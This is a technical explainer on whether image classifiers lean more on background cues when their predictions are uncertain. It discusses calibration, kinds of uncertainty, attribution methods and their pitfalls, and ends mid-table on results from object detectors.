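# Do image classifiers rely more on the background when they are uncertain?

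## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. The standard collection for research is ImageNet, whose usual version has a thousand classes. Each label names an object in the photograph, but ordinary training doesn't mark which pixels the object occupies. The network can therefore learn to use anything in the picture that helps predict the label, and the background often helps. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found in *Noise or Signal* that networks can predict labels well above chance from backgrounds alone.

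The idea that image classifiers rely more on the background when they are uncertain combines several claims, and evidence for one need not be evidence for another. The idea is plausible, because a small or badly lit object provides little information, so the rest of the picture may settle the label. A mistake made with low confidence would then be a sign that the classifier had relied on the background.

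*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviews each mistake made by ViT-3B, a very large ImageNet classifier. One photograph shows a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no desktop computer, and the network labels it "desktop computer". A classifier might make this error hesitantly, with a probability of 0.4 for "desktop computer" and 0.3 for "desk". *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a confident error. ImageNet classifiers label its web photographs of hummingbird feeders "hummingbird" with high confidence, although the photographs contain no bird.

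The feeder error is fairly clearly due to the background. The photograph contains no hummingbird, so the network must have based its label on something else in the frame, probably the feeder, which is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs and partly visible in another 15%. The cause of the desk error is less clear. A monitor beside a mouse is reasonable evidence of a computer, and the network may also have mistaken the monitor itself for one. Vasudevan and colleagues classed this error as a "spurious correlation", a category for errors in which surrounding cues may have played a part, but they judged it by looking at the picture and did not measure what the network responded to. The confident error is therefore the one more clearly due to the background. Two photographs can't establish a general pattern, but they do show that a network can rely on the background without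 being uncertain.

### From scores to confidence

For each class c the network computes a score, the logit z_c. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum runs over all classes. The predicted class is the one with the largest p_c, and that value is the classifier's confidence. With three classes and logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. If the top logit rises to 6.0 and the others don't change, confidence rises to 0.985. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The logit margin is the predicted class's logit minus the next-highest logit, which is 0.5 in the first example and 4.5 in the second.

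Confidence captures only a small part of what the network has computed. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) makes this point for ViT-B/16, a common network that describes each picture by 768 numbers just before it computes the logits. Around any given picture, small changes in 767 of the 768 directions leave confidence the same, to a first approximation. Two photographs may therefore both have a confidence of 0.55 for different reasons, one because the object was faint and the other because the object was clear but the background favoured a different class. Shin and Kim are concerned about deployed systems that accept confident predictions automatically and abstain on the rest, because a confident error then goes unnoticed.

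*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the usual definition of a calibrated classifier: for every confidence level c, it is correct on a proportion c of the predictions it makes at that level. Of ten predictions at 0.7, seven should be right. Older networks tended to be overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, meaning that their accuracy is higher than their confidence. They measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 0.094. An older vision transformer was better calibrated, with an error of 0.038, although its accuracy was only 81.8%.

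This affects any study that sorts predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6. The same bin can hold mostly mistakes in one network and mostly correct answers in another. Researchers can also move pictures between bins without changing the network. Temperature scaling, the simplest repair for miscalibration, divides every logit by one fixed number, and Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. Dividing by 2 would turn the confidence of 0.985 in the example above into 0.86, without changing the predicted label or how the network used the pixels. A finding that background use peaks between 0.5 and 0.6 would therefore apply only to the network tested, as it was calibrated at the time.

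### Why confidence can be low

Sometimes a classifier is uncertain because the image itself is ambiguous. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows a small, coarse photograph that some human annotators labelled a cat, others a dog and others a bird. More training would not make the photograph clearer, and the correct output is a probability spread over several classes. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric ("relating to chance"). *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, attributes it to noisy labels and overlapping classes, but notes that further measurements can reduce it in practice. For an ambiguous object, the background is one such measurement. A dim four-legged shape is more likely to be a cow in a pasture than in a kitchen, so it is reasonable for a classifier to use the background to decide.

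In other cases the picture is clear, but the network has seen too few like it. A familiar object from an odd angle can produce the same flat probabilities as a blurred one, but here more training data of the right sort would help. This is epistemic uncertainty ("relating to knowledge"). Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that people now use the two words for more than two distinct quantities, and that the common formulas can be poor estimates of what they are supposed to measure. The rough distinction between an ambiguous picture and a lack of knowledge still holds, but we can't simply read either one off the classifier's output.

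That caution is justified. Tao and colleagues constructed an example with three groups of data points, one of them ambiguous, with its labels split 70 to 30. They calibrated a network against the majority label, as is standard. Its calibration error against the majority label fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but its error against the real mixture of labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%, because calibration had raised confidence on the ambiguous points, where it should have stayed low. Ambiguous pictures can therefore drop out of the low-confidence bins altogether.

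Lack of knowledge can go undetected in the same way. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained sets of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups. They coloured most or all of the training images by group, so that colour alone was enough to identify the group. They then tested the networks on zeros, a digit absent from training. When enough training images had been coloured, each of the three networks was almost fully confident on most of the zeros, but they disagreed about the group. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence, even though each network's own confidence is high. Wimmer and colleagues do not claim that shortcuts are the only source of such disagreement.

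Many low-confidence mistakes probably have little to do with the background. Of the 378 errors that Vasudevan and colleagues upheld, 64.0% were confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, and they attributed only 13.8% to spurious correlation. Confusions between similar classes should come with low confidence because the classes overlap, although the review did not sort its categories by confidence. The review began with 676 apparent errors but did not uphold 298 of them, because the panel found the network's label correct or unclear, or the official label wrong or otherwise problematic.

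### Useful context and artifacts

A background cue is any information in the image outside the object to be named, such as the water around a ship. Water predicts "ship" in other people's photographs too, because ships float. A background artifact is a background cue that is linked to the label only by how the data was collected. For example, a watermark on most of a collection's horse pictures predicts "horse" only in that collection. Wimmer and colleagues make the same distinction between correlations that exist in the world and correlations introduced during data collection.

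Neuhaus and colleagues grant that using context is not a defect in itself, since people do it too. For example, when Vasudevan and colleagues' reviewers were unsure whether a yellow car was a taxi, they recognised a landmark bridge behind it, worked out the city, searched for taxis there and found the same model with the same style of licence plate, so the network's label, "taxi cab", was right. Neuhaus and colleagues call a cue "harmful" only if it triggers the label when the object is absent, as the feeder does.

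In one collection of skin-lesion pictures, the images from one hospital share a uniform white background, which is a clear artifact. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) reports the effect of painting that background black in the 16 affected images. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the predicted probabilities are spread evenly across the classes and low when one class dominates. After the edit, entropy fell under all five methods compared on a two-class task and under four of the five on a five-class task, meaning the classifiers became more confident. If that result holds up, the white background was making the classifiers uncertain, whereas the usual suspicion is that classifiers rely on the background when they are already uncertain. However, 16 images are very few, and the paper notes that the edit also changed the lighting and contrast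 around the lesion.

Context and artifact can be hard to tell apart, as with the tench, a large freshwater fish and an ImageNet class. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, found that their networks often recognised it by human fingers against a greenish background. Anglers like to pose with their catch, so most tench photographs include a hand. The hand is useful context in anglers' photographs because people do hold the tench they catch, but it also reflects who takes the pictures and why, and the cue will fail on underwater photographs. Whether a cue counts as an artifact therefore depends partly on the pictures the classifier will face, so it can't be determined from a single image.

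### Three claims in one suspicion

The suspicion about hesitant mistakes can mean any of the following.

1. The share claim: among a classifier's errors, those with low confidence have a larger background share.
2. The replacement claim: replacing the background changes low-confidence predictions more than high-confidence ones.
3. The fallback claim: the network gives the background more weight when the evidence from the object is weak.

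Background share is the fraction of an attribution map's total score that falls outside the object's outline. An attribution map scores each pixel or region by its estimated contribution to the prediction. The replacement claim is about the background effect, which is the change in the output when someone replaces or removes the background and keeps the object. Only the fallback claim, which is the one people usually have in mind, describes a mechanism.

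The share claim can be true of a network in which fallback never happens. For example, a classifier with two classes, "moth" and "hummingbird", might simply add up evidence from the object and evidence from the background. Suppose it wrongly labels two photographs of hawk moths "hummingbird", both taken in front of the same flowers. In the close-up, the moth contributes 3.6 to the logit margin in favour of "hummingbird" and the flowers contribute 0.4, so the margin is 4.0, the confidence is 0.98 and the background share is 10%. In the distant shot, the moth is tiny and contributes only 0.1, while the flowers still contribute 0.4. The margin is now 0.5, the confidence 0.62 and the background share 80%. The background share is eight times as large in the less confident error because the moth contributes less to the total, even though the classifier gives the background the same weight in both.

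The replacement claim is also true when measured in probabilities. Removing the flowers lowers confidence by about 0.01 in the close-up and about 0.10 in the distant shot, but the change in logits is 0.4 in both. Softmax flattens near the top of its range, so the same change in logits changes the probability more when the prediction is uncertain.

A classifier that adds the evidence from object and background follows Bayes' rule when the two are independent sources of evidence about the class. Their log-likelihood ratios add, so the background decides the outcome more often when the object is weaker, even though its weight stays constant. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets add evidence by construction. A BagNet computes evidence for each class from small patches of the picture and averages it over all patches to get the logits, so the effect of one region does not depend on what a distant region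 contains. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among the network's top five guesses on 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. A BagNet cannot give more weight to the background beyond a patch's width from the object when the object is weak, but the background could still account for a larger share of its errors when it is uncertain.

Some evidence suggests that difficult photographs resemble the distant moth. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that a standard network misclassifies. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) proposed that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds are an important reason for those errors, and they achieved much higher accuracy by using object detection to reduce the background's influence. Their result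 concerns accuracy, not confidence. But if hard pictures tend to have small objects and a lot of background, we would expect a larger background share among low-confidence errors whether or not fallback occurs.

Fallback can also occur without making the share claim true. If a faint bird makes the network weight the feeder more heavily, the feeder may raise the confidence to 0.95, and the picture's large background share then no longer counts toward the low-confidence bins.

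The claims therefore require different evidence. Attribution maps, combined with object outlines and errors sorted by confidence, can support or refute only the share claim. Testing the replacement claim requires pairs of pictures with the same object and different backgrounds, and the results should include changes in the logit margin, for the reason shown in the moth example. To test fallback, an experimenter must vary the object and the background together. Let m(o, b) be the logit margin between two fixed classes, given object o and background b. The experimenter weakens the object in steps, for instance by blurring it, and at each step swaps background b for another, b′, and records m(o, b) − m(o, b′). This difference stays the same at every step for an adding classifier, but under fallback it grows as the object fades.

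Ordinary networks allow such growth because their treatment of one region can depend on another. Brendel and Bethge masked patches of an image one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. In VGG-16, an older network, regions more than about 30 pixels apart interacted little, but they interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks. Interactions alone don't establish that reliance on the background grows, though, because a network that discounts the background when the object is faint would also show them.

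## How attribution methods measure reliance on the background

Any test of the claim about the background's share depends on attribution maps. Attribution methods define "contribution" differently, so two methods can give different background shares for the same picture and network.

The result also depends on which output the researcher explains. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Das and colleagues, 2016) uses the logit of a single class. Suppose the flowers behind the hawk moth raised the logits for "moth" and "hummingbird" equally. The flowers would not affect the choice between the two classes, but a map of the "hummingbird" logit would still highlight them. A map of the logit margin, the difference between the two logits, would leave them out, so the margin is the better target for explaining why the model chose one class over another.

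### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest map is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes when a pixel changes slightly. One backward pass computes it for every pixel. But the gradient measures how sensitive the logit is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes to it. In a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds the results, the gradient is the list of weights, so it is the same for every picture. A pixel with the value zero adds nothing to the logit but still gets its full weight in the map. In a deep network, the gradient can also understate a cue's contribution. If the cue is so strong that the network's response has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even though removing the cue would change the label.

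Integrated gradients deal with both problems by comparing the picture x with a baseline picture x′, often a black one. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the picture, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, write the score of pixel j as:

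IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_j dt

Here f is the output to be explained and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the background's score can be expressed as a share of that total. However, a pixel equal to the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, a black night sky behind an owl scores zero even if the network has learned that owls tend to appear against black.

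Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network. It gives sharp, detailed maps, but Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the "tiger cat" and "boxer" maps are practically indistinguishable. Maps this similar are of little use for finding out which class the background supported.

### Grad-CAM and its variants

Grad-CAM starts from inside the network. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, and each filter k produces a grid of numbers, F_k, that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the grids of a late layer and computes the gradient of the class logit z_c with respect to every cell. It averages those gradients over each grid to get one weight per grid, and then adds up the weighted grids:

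α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂z_c/∂F_k(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k F_k)

Z is the number of cells in a grid, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The last step stretches the small map L to the size of the picture.

Because Grad-CAM averages the gradients, it can attribute the logit to the wrong cells. For example, a network might have one filter and a grid of two cells, an object cell with value 4 and a background cell with value 2. If the rest of the network multiplies the object cell by 1 and the background cell by 0, the logit is 4 and the background has no influence on it. The gradients are 1 and 0, so Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by the average, 0.5. The results are 2 and 1, which is a background share of one third.

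Several variants compute the weights differently but still use one weight for a whole grid. Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It stretches each grid to the size of the picture, masks the picture with it, and takes the weight from the resulting class score. Ablation-CAM switches off one grid at a time and records the relative fall in the score. HiResCAM instead multiplies each cell by that cell's own gradient. In the example, it gives the correct values, 4 and 0.

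Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a realistic network, a version of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They permanently set some of its connections to zero during training, so that the bottom 24% of the picture could not affect the output. The network still labelled 66.5% of validation pictures correctly. They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each picture with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the unseen part. For each method, they divided the strength of the map in the unseen part by its strength over the whole picture. They measured strength as the square root of the sum of squares, so a uniform map would score about 49%. On the first set, Grad-CAM scored 22.7%, Grad-CAM++ 28.8% and Score-CAM 19.9%. EigenCAM scored 51.7%, no better than a uniform map.

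HiResCAM passed the test with a score of zero, but it can make the opposite mistake and miss part of a background that matters. Its map was blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, including a large band that could affect the output. The band lies under cells that the network ignores, but its pixels also feed into neighbouring cells that the network uses.

### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion is a more direct method, in which the researcher covers one patch of the picture, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the reference for judging whether a map is faithful to the network. Guided backpropagation had a rank correlation of only 0.168 with occlusion. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided-backpropagation map, agreed more closely, but its correlation was still only 0.261.

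When regions interact, the effects of covering one patch at a time may not add up to the effect of covering them all. Suppose a picture has only two regions, and the logit margin is 0 with both covered, 3 with only the object visible, 1 with only the background visible, and 6 with both visible. Covering the background lowers the margin by 3, and covering the object lowers it by 5. These drops add up to 8, although covering both regions lowers the margin by only 6, because the extra 2 that appears only when both are visible is counted in each drop.

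Shapley values, which come from the theory of dividing the gains of a coalition fairly, solve this by averaging over every order in which the regions could appear. The background adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is 2. The object adds 3 or 5, so its value is 4, and the total is 6 as it should be. With d regions, the value of region j is:

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

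The sum runs over all sets S of other regions, and v(S) is the output when only S is visible. An image divided into 50 regions has about 10¹⁵ such sets, so practical tools estimate the sum from a sample of them.

This fair division doesn't show whether one region changes the effect of the other, which is what the fallback claim is about. A second network that added 4 from the object and 2 from the background would have the same Shapley values as the first, even though the regions interact only in the first. A Shapley map can therefore support the share claim, but it can't show whether a network falls back on the background.

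Both methods also have to replace the hidden pixels with something, and no choice is neutral. A grey or black patch produces a picture unlike any in the training data. SHAP, the best-known Shapley tool, usually uses values drawn from other data, as if the hidden and visible parts were independent. A later version draws values that fit the visible part. If the pasture were visible, this version would be likely to fill in a cow, and the pasture would get credit for the cow. Wilming and colleagues show the same mixing in a two-feature problem, where the conditional Shapley value of one feature depends on the value of the other.

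### Minimal sufficient pixel sets

Another approach is to look for a small set of pixels that is enough for the prediction when everything else is masked. The background's share of the prediction is then the fraction of those pixels that lie outside the object. This fraction depends heavily on what counts as "enough", and there are two main rules for deciding that.

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) defines a sufficient input subset as a set of pixels that alone keeps the probability of the class at or above a fixed threshold τ. The search starts with the whole picture and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the probability least, replacing it with its average value over the data. Once every pixel is masked, the search restores them in reverse order until the probability reaches τ. The number of classifier runs grows with the square of the number of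 pixels, which is impractical for large photographs. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses gradients to choose many pixels at once when searching ImageNet pictures.

The ReX tool, described in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025), requires only that the predicted class remain the top prediction. ReX divides the picture into four parts, masks every combination of them, and checks which combinations still produce the original label. It then subdivides the successful parts and repeats the process, by default from 20 different random partitions. Pixels that keep appearing in successful combinations get a high "responsibility" score. Finally, ReX adds pixels to a blank picture in order of responsibility until the original class is the top prediction.

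The two rules behave very differently for uncertain predictions. With τ at 0.9, a misclassification made with 0.55 confidence has no sufficient input subset because even the full image doesn't reach the threshold. Lowering τ to 0.5 gives it one, but that subset must preserve nearly all of the full image's confidence, while the subset for a prediction at 0.98 can lose almost half. This alone could produce a difference in subset size between confidence bins. ReX can be applied to every prediction, but with a thousand classes, the top class can have a very low probability. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether a minimum probability should be required.

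They also object to threshold rules, specifically the one in SAG, a tool whose threshold is a fraction of the network's confidence in the full picture. If that confidence is low, a set can pass even though the network gives another class a higher probability. The objection is sound for SAG, but it doesn't apply to a fixed threshold above 0.5, because no other class can have a higher probability than one with more than half.

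Studies using the two stopping rules reached opposite findings about mistakes. Kelly and colleagues used ReX and found that all 15 networks they tested had larger sets, on average, for wrong predictions than for correct ones. The sets covered 12.2% of the picture for wrong predictions and 7.5% for correct ones in ConvNeXt-V2 Large, and 11.1% and 9.8% in ViT Large. These averages come from 500 labelled pictures, on which each network made only about 50 to 100 mistakes. *Overinterpretation*, which used fixed thresholds, reports smaller sets for wrong predictions on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. This held at every threshold, even though the networks' lower confidence in their mistakes should have made those sets larger. The stopping rule might explain the conflict, but the pictures and networks differed too. Set size also doesn't measure background use, because a large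 set can lie entirely on the object.

The location of the sets is more relevant. In *Overinterpretation*, an Inception v3 network on ImageNet needed on average only 9% of the pixels to reach a confidence of 0.9, and these were often near the borders of the picture. For a pizza they lay mostly on the plate and the table, and for a giant panda they included bamboo. These locations strongly suggest background use, but they depend partly on the search. When Carter and colleagues ran the faster, gradient-based search on CIFAR-10, it found sets near the edges that the slower search had not. They also traced one network's cluster of pixels along the bottom border to the way the slower search broke ties. They reply, correctly, that every set is sufficient, whichever search found it. But this only shows that the network could have reached that confidence from those pixels alone, and a picture can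 contain several such sets. Kelly and colleagues, citing earlier work on ReX, say that ReX's sets nearly always lie inside or overlap the outline a person would draw.

### The background share and its variants

With an attribution map A and an object mask M, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the background share is:

background share = Σ A(1 − M) / Σ A

*Lost in Context* (Adhikari and Mopuri, 2024) calls this formula "context volume attribution". The formula doesn't specify how to handle negative scores, which mark pixels that counted against the predicted class. Suppose the object covers 30% of the picture and has a total score of 6, while some background pixels add up to +3 and others to −1. The first column of results below gives the share under each convention for handling negative scores. The second column gives it for a misclassified image in which the object counted against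 the predicted class, with a score of −2, and the background counted toward it, with a score of +3.

| Convention | Object +6, background +3 and −1 | Object −2, background +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 4/10 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Positive values only | 3/9 = 0.33 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Net values | 2/8 = 0.25 | 3/1 = 3.00 |
| Absolute share divided by background area | 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 | 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 |

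The net share of 3.00 is calculated correctly, but it is not a fraction of a whole. If the map explains the logit margin, net shares are especially unstable for uncertain predictions. The net total is then small whenever the baseline's margin is also near zero, so a slight change in one region can change the share greatly. Absolute values avoid this instability, but they count background evidence against the label as if it supported the label. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so it can only give a share of the positive values. A share of 0.33 from Grad-CAM and a share of 0.40 from absolute integrated gradients may therefore describe the same behaviour.

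Most pictures are mostly background, and dividing by area corrects for this. A map of random noise would give the background in this example a share of about 0.70, so 0.40 is low. The result is the ratio of the average background pixel's score to the average score across the whole picture. A value of 1 means that background and foreground pixels score the same on average.

Correcting for the background's area can change the conclusion. Adhikari and Mopuri found similar background shares for objects that filled 30% to 50% of the picture and objects that filled less than 20%. If both groups had a share of 0.40, and the background covered 60% of the picture for the larger objects and 85% for the smaller ones, the corrected shares would be 0.67 and 0.47. The uncorrected shares would suggest that object size makes no difference, while the corrected ones would suggest that the network relies more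 on small objects relative to their area. Both measures are valid, but researchers have to choose one before they look at the results.

Some evidence suggests that the background share tracks real reliance. Adhikari and Mopuri compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one on a much smaller subset. Changing the background lowered accuracy by an average of 10.0 percentage points in the first and 14.9 in the second. The background share under Score-CAM was also higher in the second network, where it was above 60%, than in the first, where it stayed below 40%. However, this is only one pair of networks, and a difference between networks is easier to detect than a difference between bins within one network.

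### Spill, mixing and suppressor variables

A coarse map spills over the object's edge. The VGG network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues used has 14 by 14 grids for a 224 by 224 pixel picture, so each cell is 16 pixels wide. If a map is centred on a square object and spreads its score evenly over the object and half a cell (8 pixels) beyond each side, 17% of the score falls on the background when the object is 160 pixels wide, and 36% when it is 64 pixels wide, even though the network used only the object in both cases. Since small objects may also be harder to recognise, spill alone could make the share claim look true.

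Vision transformers pose a different problem because they mix information across the picture. They cut it into square patches, each represented by a list of numbers, and at every layer each patch can take in information from all the others. After several layers, the numbers for a patch of sky may describe the bird beside it, and a map built from them would assign the bird's evidence to the sky. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "a huge leap of trust" to assume that a position in a late layer's map matches the same position in the picture. It accepts the assumption for convolutional networks because they keep information roughly in place, but there is much less reason to accept it for transformers. Occlusion and integrated gradients avoid this problem because they work on the picture's pixels.

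The third problem comes from suppressor variables, and it would remain even if the map were perfectly sharp. A suppressor variable is a feature that carries no information about the label but helps the network remove noise from another feature that does. Wilming and colleagues give a minimal example. Let z be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let η be a disturbance unrelated to the class. The two features are x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η. The second feature alone doesn't help predict the class, but subtracting it from the first leaves z, which identifies the class exactly.

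In a photograph, x₁ could be the brightness of the object and x₂ the brightness of the background, which depends only on the lighting. If z is 1 and η is 2, the network computes 3 − 2 = 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assign 3 to the object and −2 to the background, so the absolute background share is 0.40. But the background contains no information about the class, and the network uses it only to correct for the lighting.

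Wilming and colleagues also worked out the general case, in which the disturbances in the two features have correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best classifier weights the features in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂, so it uses the suppressor whenever c isn't zero. They derived formulas showing that gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one prediction) and a basic form of occlusion all assign importance to the suppressor. Ignoring low scores doesn't solve this, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. The few methods that assigned the suppressor zero importance all used statistics of the data as well as the network.

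Whether this is an error depends on the question. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines importance by intervention. If the intervention is a change to the network's input, the suppressor is important, because changing it changes the output. The first definition is closer to what people mean when they suspect that the background causes hesitant mistakes. They suspect that the network took the background as evidence for the wrong class, rather than using it to correct for lighting. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that a method that credits suppressors can't identify confounders, which are features linked to the label by a common cause. A background artifact is often a confounder. Experiments that replace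 the background have the same problem, since new lighting behind the object would also upset the correction.

### Tests against known answers

Nobody knows the true attribution for ordinary photographs, so researchers build images for which it is known. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) did this for simple linear data and found that many popular methods performed poorly. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) extended this to networks that distinguish small geometric shapes on a noisy background of 8 by 8 pixels. Only the shapes carry information about the class. In one version the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, and in the other it is smoothed, so pixels beside the shape help the network cancel the noise on top of it.

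Across 16 attribution methods, the smoothed background generally lowered precision, the fraction of the highest-scoring pixels that lay on the shape. Whitening removes correlations between pixels, and three of the five whitening techniques tested nearly restored precision on average, although the benefit varied considerably between attribution methods. Whitening doesn't repair an existing classifier, because the networks had to be trained on the whitened images.

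Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for background artifacts in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using three versions of the training set that differed in which pictures had a translucent watermark. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had it. In the second, half of each had it, so it didn't help to tell them apart. In the third, no picture had it. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on pictures watermarked in the same proportions but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

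The watermark stood out in all three versions, although it should stand out mainly in the first if attribution maps reveal what a network has learned. Clark and colleagues calculated the area-corrected share for the watermarked region by dividing its average absolute score by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark present and about 1 without it, regardless of the training. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation, depending on the method, while whether it had been a useful or a useless clue in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which has no access to the network, produced a similar pattern.

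They also reversed the coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had high values. The networks did about as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers, now gave the watermark less credit than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did the same in two of the three versions. Its formula may explain this. With a baseline of zero, it multiplies every gradient by the pixel's own value, so pixels with high values get high scores.

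An unfamiliar watermark may deserve some credit if it disturbs a network. The networks trained without watermarks did get slightly worse when half the pictures had one, with AUROC falling from 0.90 to 0.87. But the networks trained on the useless watermark scored about 0.89 with or without it, and their maps highlighted it almost as strongly as those of the networks that relied on it. Some of that credit may reflect suppression, since a network has to remove the watermark to use the image underneath, but it still isn't evidence of a shortcut. The test did not include Grad-CAM, so the result may not apply to coarse maps, which have the problems described above.

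A bright or cluttered background can attract attribution simply because it is bright or cluttered, which could distort a comparison between confidence bins. If Li and colleagues are right that such backgrounds also make pictures harder to classify, low-confidence errors would show a large background share of attribution even in a network that ignored the background. Computing the same share from an edge detector would roughly show how much of the difference between bins comes from the pictures themselves. Adhikari and Mopuri found that even backgrounds painted black received more than 30% of the attribution.

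## What happens to background use when predictions are grouped by confidence

No published study appears to have tested the share claim directly by reporting the share of a classifier's errors due to the background at each confidence level. Existing studies of classifiers group predictions in other ways or measure something other than background use. The closest measurement by confidence bin comes from object detectors.

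Among the classifier studies, Carter and colleagues come closest to grouping predictions by confidence, because they compare set sizes at several confidence thresholds. But their groups overlap, since the group at 0.5 includes every picture in the group at 0.9. The wrong answers also have lower confidence, so the comparison mixes the effect of being wrong with the effect of being less sure. Like Kelly and colleagues, they compare only the size of the sets, not how much of each set lies on the background.

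*Concept Regions Matter* (2026) measures background use in misclassified pictures from Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, but doesn't group the pictures by confidence. The paper's own attribution method, CCI, gave the background an average share of 0.164, while an older method, TextSpan, gave it 0.042. The paper takes the higher figure as a sign that CCI is better at exposing reliance on the background, but nobody knows the true figure for these pictures. Because the two methods' results differ fourfold, a background share means little unless we compare it with others from the same method.

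Another paper hints at the opposite, that networks may rely more on the background when they are confident. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), which is about whether low confidence gives useful warning of errors, includes two photographs of raccoons that the network classified correctly but with low confidence. The animals' faces were visible, so the paper infers that the network relied on other features, perhaps in the background. If that is right, the network's confidence was low because the usual background was missing, and its confident raccoon predictions would be the ones supported by the background. Two photographs are only enough to raise this possibility.

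### Pixel sets and boxes in object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and gives each box a label and a confidence. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, adapted ReX to boxes and ran it on YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, which is a transformer. They used pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, and kept only those where the detector found exactly one object. For each detection, ReX looked for a minimal sufficient pixel set.

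They compared each set with the detector's box in two ways. FIN is the fraction of the set that lies inside the box, and the Dice coefficient measures how closely the set and the box coincide:

FIN = |set ∩ box| / |set|

Dice = 2 × |set ∩ box| / (|set| + |box|)

The bars stand for the number of pixels. Both measures run from 0 to 1. The fraction outside the box, 1 − FIN, is the closest equivalent to a background share, but it counts every pixel in the set equally. It also misses any background inside the box, such as the grass between a horse's legs.

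The table gives the averages for YOLO and RT-DETR in each confidence bin.

| Confidence | YOLO detections | YOLO FIN | YOLO Dice | RT-DETR detections | RT-DETR FIN | RT-DETR Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20–0.29 | 194 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 22 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.29–0.38 | 313 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 27 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 0.38–0.47 | 236 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 16 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 0.47–0.56 | 245 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
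| 0.56–0.64 | 293 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
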